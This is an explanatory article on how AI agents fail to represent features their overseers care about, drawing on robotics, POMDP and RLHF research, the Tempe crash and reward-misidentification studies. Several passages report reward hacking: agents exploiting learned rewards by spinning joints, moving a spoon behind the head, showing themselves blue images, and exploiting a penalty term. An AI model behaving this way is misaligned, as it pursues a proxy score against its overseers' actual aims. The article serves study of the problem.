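# When an AI agent cannot represent what its overseers care about

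## How a feature can be missing from an agent

People steer AI agents by demonstrating tasks, comparing attempts, correcting mistakes and giving orders. An agent's overseer is the person or group whose judgments train or correct it. The overseer's feedback concerns things in the world, such as a pedestrian in the road or a false sentence in a summary. It can teach the agent to act on those things only if something inside the agent changes when they change. Researchers in robotics, in reinforcement learning (training an agent by reward) and on language models have all found agents that don't meet this condition. The failure takes several forms, and a fix for one often doesn't help with another.

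On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the vehicle logged no sensor failure. The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". Its label for her changed between vehicle, "other" and bicycle, but was never pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so 2.5 seconds before impact it still predicted that she was a bicycle that would travel along the neighbouring lane. Even a correct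 label might not have been enough, because the software did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and could predict that they would cross only from a steady track. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the inattention of the vehicle's human operator, who was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. Uber later made the software keep an object's track when its label changed and added jaywalking as a possible goal. Both changes affected how the software used data that its sensors already delivered.

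### From the world to the action

Explaining how the system in Tempe failed to represent the crossing pedestrian requires four terms. The *state* is everything about the situation that could affect the outcome, whether or not anyone observes it. An *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the agent or the overseer. A *feature* is a property of the situation that is a function of the state, such as "a person is crossing the road". The *representation* is the set of internal values that an agent computes from its observations and bases its behaviour on. In Tempe, the woman was part of the state and appeared in the radar and lidar observations, but no value in the representation stood for a person crossing.

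*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 100 robotics papers, describes both the human and the robot in terms of observations and representations. They share a state s but receive different observations, o_H and o_R, and each condenses a history of observations into a representation, φ_H(o_H) or φ_R(o_R). The human judges the robot's behaviour using φ_H, but the robot's learning method treats that judgment as if it were based on φ_R. Where the two representations differ, the robot may learn the wrong lesson from good feedback, and Bobu and colleagues consider it unreasonable to assume that they will match automatically.

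In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, for example, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot arm to feed a person with a spoon. The feature to trace is "food is on the spoon".

Food is *unobserved* when nothing that reaches the robot depends on it. Suppose the robot receives only its joint angles and the positions of the spoon and the head. A full spoon and an empty one then produce the same readings (this is called aliasing), and no later computation on those readings can distinguish them. But a robot that remembers scooping up food ten seconds ago and holding the spoon level since then has good evidence that the spoon is full, even without a food sensor. Whether a feature is observed therefore depends on the robot's whole history of observations, not just the latest reading.

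Food is *unencoded* when the robot's observations vary with the food but its representation does not. For example, a robot might have a camera and a neural network that reduces each image to a dozen numbers. If those numbers encode only the positions of the spoon and mouth, the network has discarded the information about food that was in the image.

It is not obvious how easy a feature must be to recover before it counts as encoded. A robot that works directly on raw pixels has discarded nothing, but it may need a great deal of data to get from pixels to "food on the spoon". Bobu and colleagues therefore require that recovery be *easy*. They look for a linear map F from the robot's representation to the human's that minimizes the error ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖², summed over sequences of states. They also penalize each dimension of the robot's representation, to keep out irrelevant detail.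 Encoding is then a matter of degree, and a feature that takes a large network and thousands of labels to extract is effectively missing for an overseer who can spare only an afternoon.

Another task from Tien and colleagues, scratching an itch, shows that receiving the information needed to compute a feature is different from having the feature. A proper scratch means touching the right spot, moving the point of contact by more than a set distance and keeping the force under a limit. The learned scoring function received every quantity needed to work this out, along with more than 52,000 comparisons. Robots trained on it succeeded in 1.3% of trials, against 97% for robots trained on the true score. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a single ready-made input, "scratched". These results come from learned scores and behaviour, so they don't show whether the network failed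 to compute the feature or computed it and gave it no weight.

Food is *unused* when the representation carries it and the behaviour takes no account of it. Let the robot score each possible movement as

score = w₁ × (closeness of spoon to mouth) + w₂ × (food on spoon).

If w₂ is zero, the second value can be perfectly accurate and the arm will still move as though the spoon were empty.

A mismatch can also arise in two other ways. The agent may have a feature that the overseer does not observe. For example, a carer might judge the robot by a video that shows the spoon at the mouth but not the food on the floor. Or the agent and overseer may both have the relevant facts but group them differently. A robot might encode "load on the spoon", which covers both soup and a scrap of napkin.

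| Where the gap lies | In the feeding task | Kind of repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unobserved by the agent | No sensor reading depends on the food | A new sensor, or an action that gathers the information |
| Unencoded | The camera shows the food; the internal values do not vary with it | Training aimed at the feature itself, for example with labels |
| Unused | The internal values vary with the food; the movement does not | Feedback or reward under which the feature makes a difference |
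| Unobserved by the overseer | The video leaves out the floor | A better view, or help with checking |
| Encoded under other concepts | "Load" stands where the overseer thinks "food" | A translation, or examples that separate the two concepts |

A mistaken diagnosis wastes effort on fixes that will not work, such as collecting ten thousand more comparisons when the robot lacks the necessary sensor, or installing a better camera when the robot gives the feature a weight of zero.

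### Decision processes, fully and partly observed

Most research on these failures uses a mathematical framework called the Markov decision process. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a). A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A good policy earns a high expected sum of rewards, in which later rewards usually count for less. The agent may be unsure what its actions will do, but it always knows exactly which state it is in.

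The partially observable version drops that assumption. It adds a set of observations and a function O(s′, a, o), the probability of receiving observation o when action a has led to state s′. An agent that simply maps its latest observation to an action will do the same thing in every place that looks the same, "hardly a promising approach", as Kaelbling and colleagues put it. They have the agent maintain a *belief* instead, a probability distribution over states given everything observed and done so far. After action a and observation o, the new belief in s′ is

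b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b),

where the denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one.

In one example, a robot moves along a corridor of four squares in which only the goal, square 3, looks different from the rest. The robot starts on square 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability, and one step in ten goes the wrong way. After it steps east and does not observe the goal, it assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 to squares 1, 2 and 4. After another step east with the same result, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The three squares still look identical, but the robot can begin to tell them apart using its record of past moves.

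But a belief is of limited help when a feature is missing. Kaelbling and colleagues assume a complete and correct model of the world, and a belief is a probability distribution over the states in that model. A feeding robot whose model distinguishes "food on spoon" from "no food on spoon" can be unsure which is true and tilt its camera to find out. If the model lacks that distinction, the robot cannot be uncertain about it, so it has no reason to look.

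### Feedback as a choice

In the definition above, the reward is given. In practice somebody has to supply it, and people are bad at writing down a formula for what they want. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the usual substitutes share one structure. Each piece of feedback is a choice c from a set of options C, and a "grounding" ψ translates each option into robot behaviour. The person picks better options more often:

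P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))), with the sum running over all options c′ in C.

Here r is the reward that the robot is trying to infer, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. What differs from one form of feedback to another is the set of options and the translation:

- In a comparison, the overseer sees two trajectories (recorded courses of behaviour) and picks one.
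- In a demonstration, the overseer performs the task, and the options are all the trajectories that he or she could have shown.
- In a correction, the overseer pushes the moving arm. The options are all possible pushes, and the translation bends the rest of the planned path smoothly to fit the push.
- An order such as "keep the spoon level" stands for all the trajectories that comply with it.

Switching the robot off also fits, because it shows that the person prefers the robot's path so far, followed by standing still, to whatever the robot was about to do.

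Feedback of any of these kinds carries information only about features on which the options differ. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room that has a rug in it. A comparison between two routes that both end at the goal can teach the robot to avoid the rug, but it teaches nothing about the goal. A demonstration can teach the robot about the goal, because the routes the demonstrator didn't choose include some that never reach it. A feature can therefore go unused because no overseer ever offered a choice between options that differed on it. And if the robot's representation cannot register a difference between two options, the robot treats them as the same, regardless of what the overseer had in mind.

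### Learning from comparisons in two steps

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is now based on comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the method, describes a two-step version as the standard way to fit large language models to human preferences, usually after a first round of training on demonstrations.

The first step fits a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour and stands in for the overseer's judgment. People compare pairs of outputs, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the choices as well as possible. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which is the formula of Jeon and colleagues with two options and β set to 1:

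P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

If the robot spills the food in trajectory A, which scores 1, and delivers it in trajectory B, which scores 3, the predicted probability of choosing B is exp(3) / (exp(1) + exp(3)), or about 0.88. Scores of 101 and 103 would give the same probability because only the difference between scores affects the prediction. If the reward model cannot observe the food and the two recordings are otherwise identical, it gives A and B the same score whatever its parameters. The predicted probability then stays at 0.5, even if every overseer prefers B.

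For language models, engineers commonly build the reward model by taking a pretrained model and replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number. In the simplest case, that number is a weighted sum of the model's internal values. Liu and colleagues count 4,096 of these values for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. Training usually adjusts the whole network, not just the final weights, so the model can learn to represent a new feature if the text contains it and representing it helps predict the comparisons.

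In the second step, reinforcement learning trains the agent to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for straying far from its earlier behaviour. Without the penalty, the agent may exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Newer one-stage methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and fit the agent directly to the comparisons.

Liu and colleagues treat a language model's prompt as the state and its response as the action. In the vocabulary above, a prompt is only an observation. In one of their examples, a model was asked who South Africa's president is and answered Jacob Zuma. The preferred answer named Cyril Ramaphosa as of the model's last update and advised checking a current source. Who holds the office today is part of the state, but the prompt does not reveal it.

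Two-step RLHF involves two learners, the reward model and the agent, and a feature can be missing from either. In the feeding task, which used a formula in place of human overseers, Tien and colleagues measured 97.3% success when the reward model could observe the food and 4.0% when it could not. A robot with the same partial view, trained on the true reward instead of a learned one, succeeded 99.0% of the time. The robot could therefore learn to feed someone without observing the food, as long as its reward depended on the food.

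### Lacking a feature and not caring about it

Suppose two feeding robots both tip the spoon on the way to the mouth. One has no internal value for food and scores movements by w₁ × closeness. The other has such a value and scores them by w₁ × closeness + 0 × food. These are the same function, so the robots will make the same movements in every situation, and nobody can tell them apart by watching. The spilled food therefore doesn't show whether a robot is ignorant of food or indifferent to it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the general point that a harmful outcome cannot by itself establish misalignment, since well-aligned systems can cause harm by accident and misaligned ones don't always cause it.

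*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, uses a stricter test. It counts a model as misaligned only if the model could have done what the user wanted and could also distinguish situations where the user wants it from situations where the user does not. The researchers gave Codex programming problems preceded by correct solutions to other problems, by subtly buggy ones, or by none, and the buggy prompts led to buggy code. A model that solves a problem after correct examples but fails it after buggy ones had the ability to solve it. The drop in quality alone does not show whether the model also registered that the user did not want more bugs.

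The same two conditions distinguish the robots. One test is to retrain both with a reward that requires different behaviour for full and empty spoons, such as going back for a refill when the spoon is empty. The robot that encodes food can learn this by changing a weight, but the other can only guess, or rely on whatever happens to accompany an empty spoon, until someone gives it a way to register the food. Simply rewarding food delivered can mislead, because the robot without the feature may learn to hold every spoon level, full or empty, and do very well, as the 99% result suggests. Researchers can instead fit a probe, a small model trained to predict the feature from the agent's internal values.

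## When different situations look identical to the agent

A driving agent trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles may respond to an ambulance on a real road as it would to any large white vehicle, and drive on instead of pulling over. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) uses this case to illustrate aliasing, where different states produce the same observation or representation.

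Some invented payoffs show what aliasing costs. Suppose driving on earns +1 normally and −100 if an ambulance is near, while pulling over earns 0 either way. If an ambulance is near with probability p, driving on earns an average of

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−100) = 1 − 101p.

A driver who cannot tell the two cases apart should therefore drive on only if p is below 1/101, or about 0.0099. An informed driver pulls over only for ambulances and averages 1 − p. At p = 0.005, the uninformed driver does best by driving on and averages 0.495, compared with 0.995 for the informed driver. The loss of 0.5 comes entirely from blocking ambulances. At p = 0.05, the uninformed driver does best by always pulling over and averages 0, compared with 0.95 for the informed driver. This loss comes entirely from stopping when there is no ambulance. An agent that kept driving at p = 0.05 because its simulator had no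 ambulances would average −4.05.

Feedback can teach the agent what p is, and so which of the two actions is better on average. But even with a million labelled examples, the agent cannot earn more than 0.495 on average in the first case or 0 in the second, because it cannot choose differently in states that look the same. Choosing at random doesn't help, since a mixture of the two actions earns an average between theirs. This limit applies when the agent lacks the sensor it needs or its representation is fixed. If the camera shows the ambulance and training can still change the representation, labels may teach the agent to tell the states apart.

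In this example the loss never reaches 1 per decision, because the agent can always pull over at a small loss. Other problems have no such limit. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan describe a problem with two actions and two states that look the same. In each state the right action pays R and moves the agent to the other state, where the other action is the right one. The wrong action pays −R and leaves the agent where it is. If R is 1 and each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, an agent that can tell the states apart earns 10 in total. An agent that always takes the same action earns at most −8, and one that tosses a coin at every step averages 0. These gaps grow in proportion to R, so the loss from confusing two states has no upper limit.

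Aliasing can also distort what an agent learns about situations that it *can* tell apart. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) describes an agent facing one of two doors, with treasure behind the left door and a tiger behind the right. The agent knows which door it faces, but both rooms are dark and look the same from inside. Its latest observation is enough to choose the best action. Many learning methods, however, estimate the value of a situation from the estimated value of whatever comes next. The two dark rooms share one averaged value, so under the policy that the paper works through, the two doors also end up with equal values. Longer training does not remove the error, because learning settles at those values.

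### Finding the blind spots

An agent with this problem has little chance of noticing it alone. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, a longer follow-up by Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), explains why the usual warning signs fail. Methods that detect unusual inputs need features that set those inputs apart, and the agent lacks those features. Its uncertainty estimates are misleading for the same reason, so it can be highly confident and wrong.

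Their remedy is to have an overseer who does see the real state label a limited number of cases. The agent does not use the labels to change its driving. It learns where its driving is unreliable, so that it can ask for help there. Write o for what the agent sees, π(o) for the action it learned in the simulator, and A(s, a) for the overseer's verdict on action a in real state s, with 0 for acceptable and 1 for unacceptable. Then o is a *blind spot* if

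A(s, π(o)) = 1 for at least one real state s that looks like o.

The definition does not depend on how often the bad state occurs. At p = 0.005, driving on is the best single action available, but the observation is still a blind spot. The definition identifies where asking could help. In the ambulance example, asking an informed overseer is worth up to 0.5 at p = 0.005 and up to 0.95 at p = 0.05, so whether to ask depends on whether the drawbacks of asking are smaller than that benefit.

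One "unacceptable" label is enough to show that an observation is unsafe, because the definition requires only one bad state. The overseer can't prove an observation safe by collecting "acceptable" labels, however many there are, because they may not have met the bad state yet. If an ambulance is near in one case out of 200, a hundred independent checks will find no problem about 61% of the time. The overseer would need about 600 checks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one ambulance.

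Demonstrations add a different kind of noise. When the overseer is in control and the agent compares its own choice with the overseer's, a difference may mean that the agent's choice was unacceptable or that both choices were fine. Disagreement can still be informative. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the fact that a near-optimal expert who acts differently in the same recorded state may be responding to something that wasn't recorded.

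Ramakrishnan and colleagues combine conflicting labels with the Dawid-Skene algorithm, which statisticians developed in 1979 to estimate observers' error rates. The algorithm first treats the share of "unacceptable" labels on each observation as the probability that the observation is a blind spot. It uses those probabilities to estimate how common blind spots are and how often blind spots and safe observations produce each label. It then revises the probabilities using these estimates, and repeats both steps until the probabilities settle. If the overseer judged the agent's own actions, the researchers also set the probability that a safe observation produces an "unacceptable" label to zero in advance. A majority vote would do badly here because it would declare an observation safe after 95 "acceptable" labels and 5 "unacceptable" ones.

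A classifier then extends the results to unlabelled observations. Blind spots are rare, so the researchers repeat them in the training data to keep the classifier from classifying everything as safe. They set its threshold so that it flags blind spots at about the rate estimated from the labels.

They tested the method on two simple games, with a program as the overseer. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. The "real" version adds bad fruit, which the agent should avoid but cannot distinguish from good fruit. A strict overseer accepted only the best action, while a lenient one rejected only the worst mistakes. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged observations that are blind spots with the share of blind spots that the classifier flags.

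| Feedback in Catcher | Strict, labelled observations | Strict, new observations | Lenient, labelled observations | Lenient, new observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, overseer judges the agent's action | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random states, agent compares its action with the overseer's | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations, overseer then reviews the differences | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
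| Demonstrations, agent compares actions | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Corrections while the agent acts | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

The source of the labels mattered more than their accuracy. Noisy labels from random states gave far better results than carefully reviewed demonstrations. A skilled player stays away from bad fruit, so demonstrations rarely include the states in which the agent goes wrong. Corrections work better when the overseer is lenient, because the agent gets close to trouble before the overseer steps in. The researchers acknowledge that random states are the least realistic option, because people give feedback while somebody is performing the task.

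The second game, a version of FlappyBird, tested how much the map of blind spots helps in use. The bird must pass between pipes, and in the "real" version some pipes are copper, but the agent cannot tell which. Flying high near a copper pipe incurs a penalty of 100. With a lenient overseer, an agent that never asked for help averaged about −316 and one that always asked averaged 12.7. An agent that had learned from corrections asked 14% of the time and averaged −125. That closes 58% of the gap between the other two, but it is still a bad result in a game where good play earns a positive score.

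With reviewed demonstrations, the agent scored −373, which was worse than never asking. The review had correctly marked the agent's opening moves as acceptable, so the agent did not ask at that point and went on to fly high. With unreviewed demonstrations, the agent treated every difference from the overseer as a warning, so it asked more often (23%) and scored −186.

The 2020 paper points out that corrections also leave a gap. An overseer who steers the agent away early never labels the most dangerous states, so an agent that *starts* near one has no warning. The researchers address this by predicting where the agent was heading and applying the label to those future states too. They also found that imperfect demonstrators could be more useful than perfect ones, because their mistakes produced more varied labels.

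The method assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent can see. An agent with no feature for "ambulance" may still register size and colour, and learn to ask about large white vehicles. Catcher provided such a clue because bad fruit fell only on the right-hand side of the screen and the agent could see each fruit's position. If the hidden danger were equally likely whatever the agent saw, the classifier would have no basis for generalising from its labels, and the agent would have to ask in every situation or in none.

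### What memory restores

An agent with a little memory can easily solve the two-state problem of Singh and colleagues by alternating between its two actions. It makes at most one mistake and then earns R at every step, for a total of at least 8 out of a possible 10. The states always look identical, but the agent can use its own history to tell them apart. Without memory, an agent is limited to a fixed rule from observations to actions. Finding the best such rule is computationally hard, and even the best one can perform very poorly, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore.

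The standard way to use history is to maintain a belief. Return to the driver who faces a 0.005 chance of an ambulance. Suppose that cars ahead pull over in 60% of cases when an ambulance is near and in 2% of cases when none is. The driver sees them pull over and then loses sight of them around a bend. A driver with no memory is back to 0.005 and drives on. One who keeps a belief puts the probability at

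0.005 × 0.6 / (0.005 × 0.6 + 0.995 × 0.02) ≈ 0.13,

which is well above 1/101, and pulls over. If the cars do not pull over, the probability drops to about 0.002 and the driver continues. This policy averages 0.78, which recovers a little over half of the loss from aliasing. Most of the remainder comes from ambulances that arrive without any such sign, and a little comes from pulling over when the cars ahead did so but no ambulance was near.

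How much missing information an agent can recover depends on what it still observes. *Success in Humanoid Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observation* (2025) describes experiments that removed groups of variables from a simulated humanoid's observations. With velocity, mass and inertia removed, the humanoid learned much more slowly but could still partly reconstruct the missing information, given enough training. It learned successfully when it could observe velocity but not mass, inertia and force.

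### When the model behind the belief is wrong

The driver above knew that 60% and 2% were the right figures. A real agent has to learn such figures from data, and its errors carry over into its beliefs and into any reward it infers from them. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyzes mathematically how this happens when the reward is learned from comparisons. The learner uses a learned model of the world to turn each recording into a sequence of beliefs. It replaces the unknown features of each state with their average under the belief, adds up these averages over the recording, and fits a reward to the overseer's choices.

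Errors in a belief can build up, because each new belief is computed from the last. Zolnouri and Cayci bound the build-up with two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, κ_P, measures how quickly the world forgets. Take any two states and the same action, and compare the probabilities of what comes next: κ_P is the smallest overlap between the two distributions. The second, κ_Φ, is the smallest overlap between the distributions of observations that two states produce. At κ_Φ = 1, observations say nothing about the state. The stability condition is

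α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

If this condition holds, the expected distance between the learned belief and the ideal one (the belief the true model would give from the same history) never exceeds c / (1 − α), where c is the error that a single step can add. c is proportional to the errors in the learned model. In a four-state example with κ_P = 0.71 and κ_Φ = 0.32, α is 0.88, so the bound is about eight times c.

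The error in the estimated reward then has three parts. The first comes from having a limited number of comparisons and shrinks as the overseer supplies more. The second comes from errors in the beliefs, and the third from a correction the method needs to handle those errors. In the bound, the second and third parts don't shrink with more comparisons. Their sum scales with the square root of the belief error, so halving it requires cutting the belief error to a quarter. Zolnouri and Cayci tested this pattern on synthetic data with up to 50,000 comparisons. More comparisons reduced the error, and for a given number of comparisons, less accurate beliefs generally led to a less accurate reward estimate.

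The stability condition is easier to meet when observations are less informative, because a larger κ_Φ makes α smaller. The bound measures how far the agent's belief is from the ideal belief, which can itself be inaccurate. When observations carry no information about a variable, the ideal belief about it is no better than the prior. A driver with no evidence about ambulances who puts the probability at exactly 0.005 has zero belief error by this measure, but still does worse than the informed driver by 0.5 per decision.

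The condition also excludes hidden facts that never change. For these, κ_P is 0, so the inequality would require κ_Φ to be greater than 1, which is impossible. Zolnouri and Cayci describe their condition as sufficient rather than necessary, and as conservative when the world is nearly deterministic. Beliefs about permanent facts may therefore still be reliable, but this result doesn't guarantee it.

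The analysis also assumes that the overseer chooses according to the reward expected under the ideal belief, which uses only the agent's observations. An overseer who can see the ambulance will choose differently, which makes the problem harder for a reward model without that input.

### Can an objective over observations express a concern about the world?

So far the agent has been unable to see something that affects its reward. Designers can create a related problem by defining the reward in terms of what the agent sees. Alex Turner argues in *What You See Isn’t Always What You Want* (2019) that such a reward may be unable to produce good behaviour, however carefully it is designed. Turner imagines an ideal judge, moral and intelligent, who considers each camera image at length and gives it a score. Even this judge has no way to score a completely black image, because its worth depends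 on what is happening outside the frame. Similarly, an image of people dying might show real deaths or be a skilful fake.

One could give each image the average value of the situations that could have produced it. For an image that might or might not involve an ambulance, driving on would score 1 − 101p. But that average is correct only while p stays the same, and a capable agent's choices can change p. The agent may find ways to produce high-scoring images in situations that nobody wanted. In Turner's example, a reward for blue pixels is meant to make the agent look at blue objects, but the agent can maximize it by showing itself solid blue images forever. A reader's summary below the post adds the example of a robot that should gather the blue blocks in a room. The reward works if the robot can only move blocks, but fails if it also has a brush and blue paint. Turner concludes that whether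 a reward function is aligned depends on the environment it is used in.

Turner qualifies the argument in several ways. It concerns farsighted agents and rewards that score one observation, or a short run of them, at a time. Richer observations probably ease the problem. The problem does not arise in a fully observable world, at least if that world is deterministic and has finitely many states, because some reward then always makes the desired policy the only optimal one. The argument also does not apply to methods that score whole recordings, such as learning from human comparisons.

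Scoring whole histories lets a designer express more preferences. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that if someone's preferences over histories satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, a reward can represent them exactly. The reward at each step is the change in the value of the history so far. In general, this requires the agent to remember the complete history. A reward based only on the latest step requires a further axiom. But if two worlds produce the same observations from beginning to end, any objective over the agent's observations must score them equally, even if an ambulance was delayed in only one of them.

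Bowling and colleagues distinguish such goals, which the agent can compute from its own observations, from the goals of a designer who observes the world separately. A designer who sees more can base the reward on something the agent never observes. The feeding robot that trained on the true reward learned this way. This works only if the designer can see that feature during training and a single way of acting does well in all the states that look alike to the agent.

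Another option is to define the objective over the agent's model of the world. One reply to Turner proposes this and argues that it splits the task into building an accurate model and identifying the good states within it. Turner worries that unless the model has a very clean boundary around what people care about, the agent will find states that fit the model's concept but not the human one. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Vanessa Kosoy drops the requirement that the agent perceive its reward at all. The agent can estimate the reward at any moment by running an experiment, which may have drawbacks. For example, a driver at a blind bend could slow down and listen for a siren. Both proposals need a model that already distinguishes a road with an ambulance from one without.

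## Learning from comparisons that depend on something the learner cannot see

Suppose the overseers of a feeding robot like it to be quick but dislike spilled food, and their reward is 2x − 5u, where x is the robot's speed and u is the amount it spills. The reward model receives the speed but nothing that depends on the spills. Training will then give speed a weight that also reflects how spilling varied with speed in the recordings. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

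If the overseers give numerical scores and the true reward is ax + bu, a least-squares fit (one that minimizes the squared errors) gives x the weight

Cov(x, ax + bu) / Var(x) = a + b × Cov(x, u) / Var(x).

The ratio Cov(x, u) / Var(x) is how much u rises, on average, when x rises by one unit. If each extra unit of speed came with 0.2 units of spilled food, the learned weight is 2 − 5 × 0.2 = 1. This weight correctly summarizes the recordings, in which a robot that moved one unit faster earned one more point on average. More recordings of the same kind won't change the weight, and testing it on held-out recordings won't reveal a problem.

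An agent that optimizes the learned reward moves as fast as it can, and at those speeds each extra unit of speed might spill a whole unit of food. Each extra unit of speed then changes the true reward by 2 − 5 = −3, while the learned reward still rises by 1. Removing the bias would not help. If speed and spills had been unrelated in the recordings, least squares would have found the correct weight of 2, and the agent would have had even more reason to speed up. The harm occurs because the relation between x and u changes once the agent starts optimizing, and a reward model that never receives u cannot account for the change.

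The formula is exact for least squares but only a guide for the Bradley-Terry model, in which an omitted variable can distort the weight on x even when the two are unrelated. Suppose one recording in each pair is one unit faster and is equally likely to show one unit more or one unit less spillage than the other. Overseers choose the faster recording with probability 0.047 if it shows more spillage and 0.999 if it shows less. A reward model that cannot observe the spillage fits the average, 0.523, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.09 on speed, whereas least squares on numerical scores would give a weight of 2.

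### Accurate reward models, failing robots

Tien and colleagues, whose feeding and scratching robots appeared earlier, studied this problem systematically. They describe preferences with a causal graph in which causal features x determine the reward, sometimes together with features u that the learner cannot see. A person's choice between two trajectories depends on the trajectories' rewards and on the person's noise and bias. The learner also receives nuisance features z, which do not affect the reward but may correlate with x, either because something else influences both or because of how the researchers collected the data.

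A reward model can predict choices well by relying on z, or on a relation between x and the reward that holds only in the training data. The model then makes few errors on held-out comparisons but produces bad behaviour when an agent optimizes it, a failure Tien and colleagues call *reward misidentification*.

To generate comparisons, they trained an expert on the true reward and then replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. They compared every pair of 324 such trajectories, 52,326 pairs in total, and labelled each comparison using the true reward. In the main experiment, the reward model's inputs included everything needed to compute that reward. The three tasks were feeding, scratching an itch, and reaching a target with the tip of a two-jointed arm.

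| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the learned reward scored the failing policy above the successful one, so weak reinforcement learning does not explain the failures. In the feeding task, the failing policy scored 277 on the learned reward and −27 on the true reward, while the successful policy scored 124 and 129.

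The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the training data, joint speed was slightly correlated with reward, and spinning raised joint speed far beyond anything in the recordings. The feeding robot moved the spoon past the diner's face and behind the head. Its reward model had learned to reward a low *signed* distance between spoon and mouth instead of the correct absolute distance. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the two distances are equal.

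Removing nuisance features helped the reaching arm, almost in proportion to the number removed. It did not help the feeding robot, whose main error concerned a feature that mattered. Noisy labels also made the policies much worse. Simulated raters who chose at random in proportion to the Bradley-Terry probabilities mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, and test accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

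A larger network can make the problem harder to notice. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between the learned and true rewards using EPIC, a metric that ignores differences that cannot affect the best policy. A larger network came slightly closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training data (0.21 against 0.23), but was further away on the states that agents reached by optimizing the learned reward (0.71 against 0.60).

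Tien and colleagues suspect that the scratching robot needed the ready-made input "scratched" because reward models favour simple correlations that hold throughout a recording, whereas a scratch depends on several variables that each matter only at certain moments. Ready-made inputs can help with text too. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models four features of each response: its length, whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was, and how closely it matched the prompt. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, prediction scores rose from below 0.74 to as high as 0.84. All four features can be computed from the text, so they made information easier to use without adding any. These scores measure only how well the models predict choices, and in the robot experiments policies could fail even when predictions were good.

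Tien and colleagues tried two fixes. They penalized the agent for leaving the region that the training data covered, which made performance worse because the agent found ways to exploit the penalty as well. Over 50 rounds, they also collected new comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour, but the policies still performed poorly.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, had more success by choosing comparisons carefully. In some of their tasks, an agent carries a glass of water across a grid to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recordings mostly show agents walking straight to the goal and stopping there, still water predicts success, and a reward model may learn to reward standing still anywhere. Their method selects the recording whose rank would reveal most about the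 reward model's weights. The rater then places it in order among all the recordings ranked so far.

In a version with lava to avoid, this raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7. The method clearly improved on standard training in four of the six tasks and made little difference in the other two. Each task had only five runs, and Chen and colleagues call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong". Their approach depends on the reward model receiving both the goal and the water. If it received only the water, it could not distinguish recordings that ended in the right place from those that ended in the wrong place, however they were chosen.

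Tien and colleagues did not find misidentification in every task. With 7,140 or more comparisons, their reward model for a simulated running robot roughly matched the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. They generated all the preferences from formulas, so their experiments show what can go wrong even with cooperative raters but provide little evidence of how often it does with real ones.

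### Feeding without sight of the food

In the main experiment, the reward model had the information but used it incorrectly. The information was missing in the feeding test without sight of the food, where the success rate was 4.0% with a learned reward and 99.0% with the true reward.

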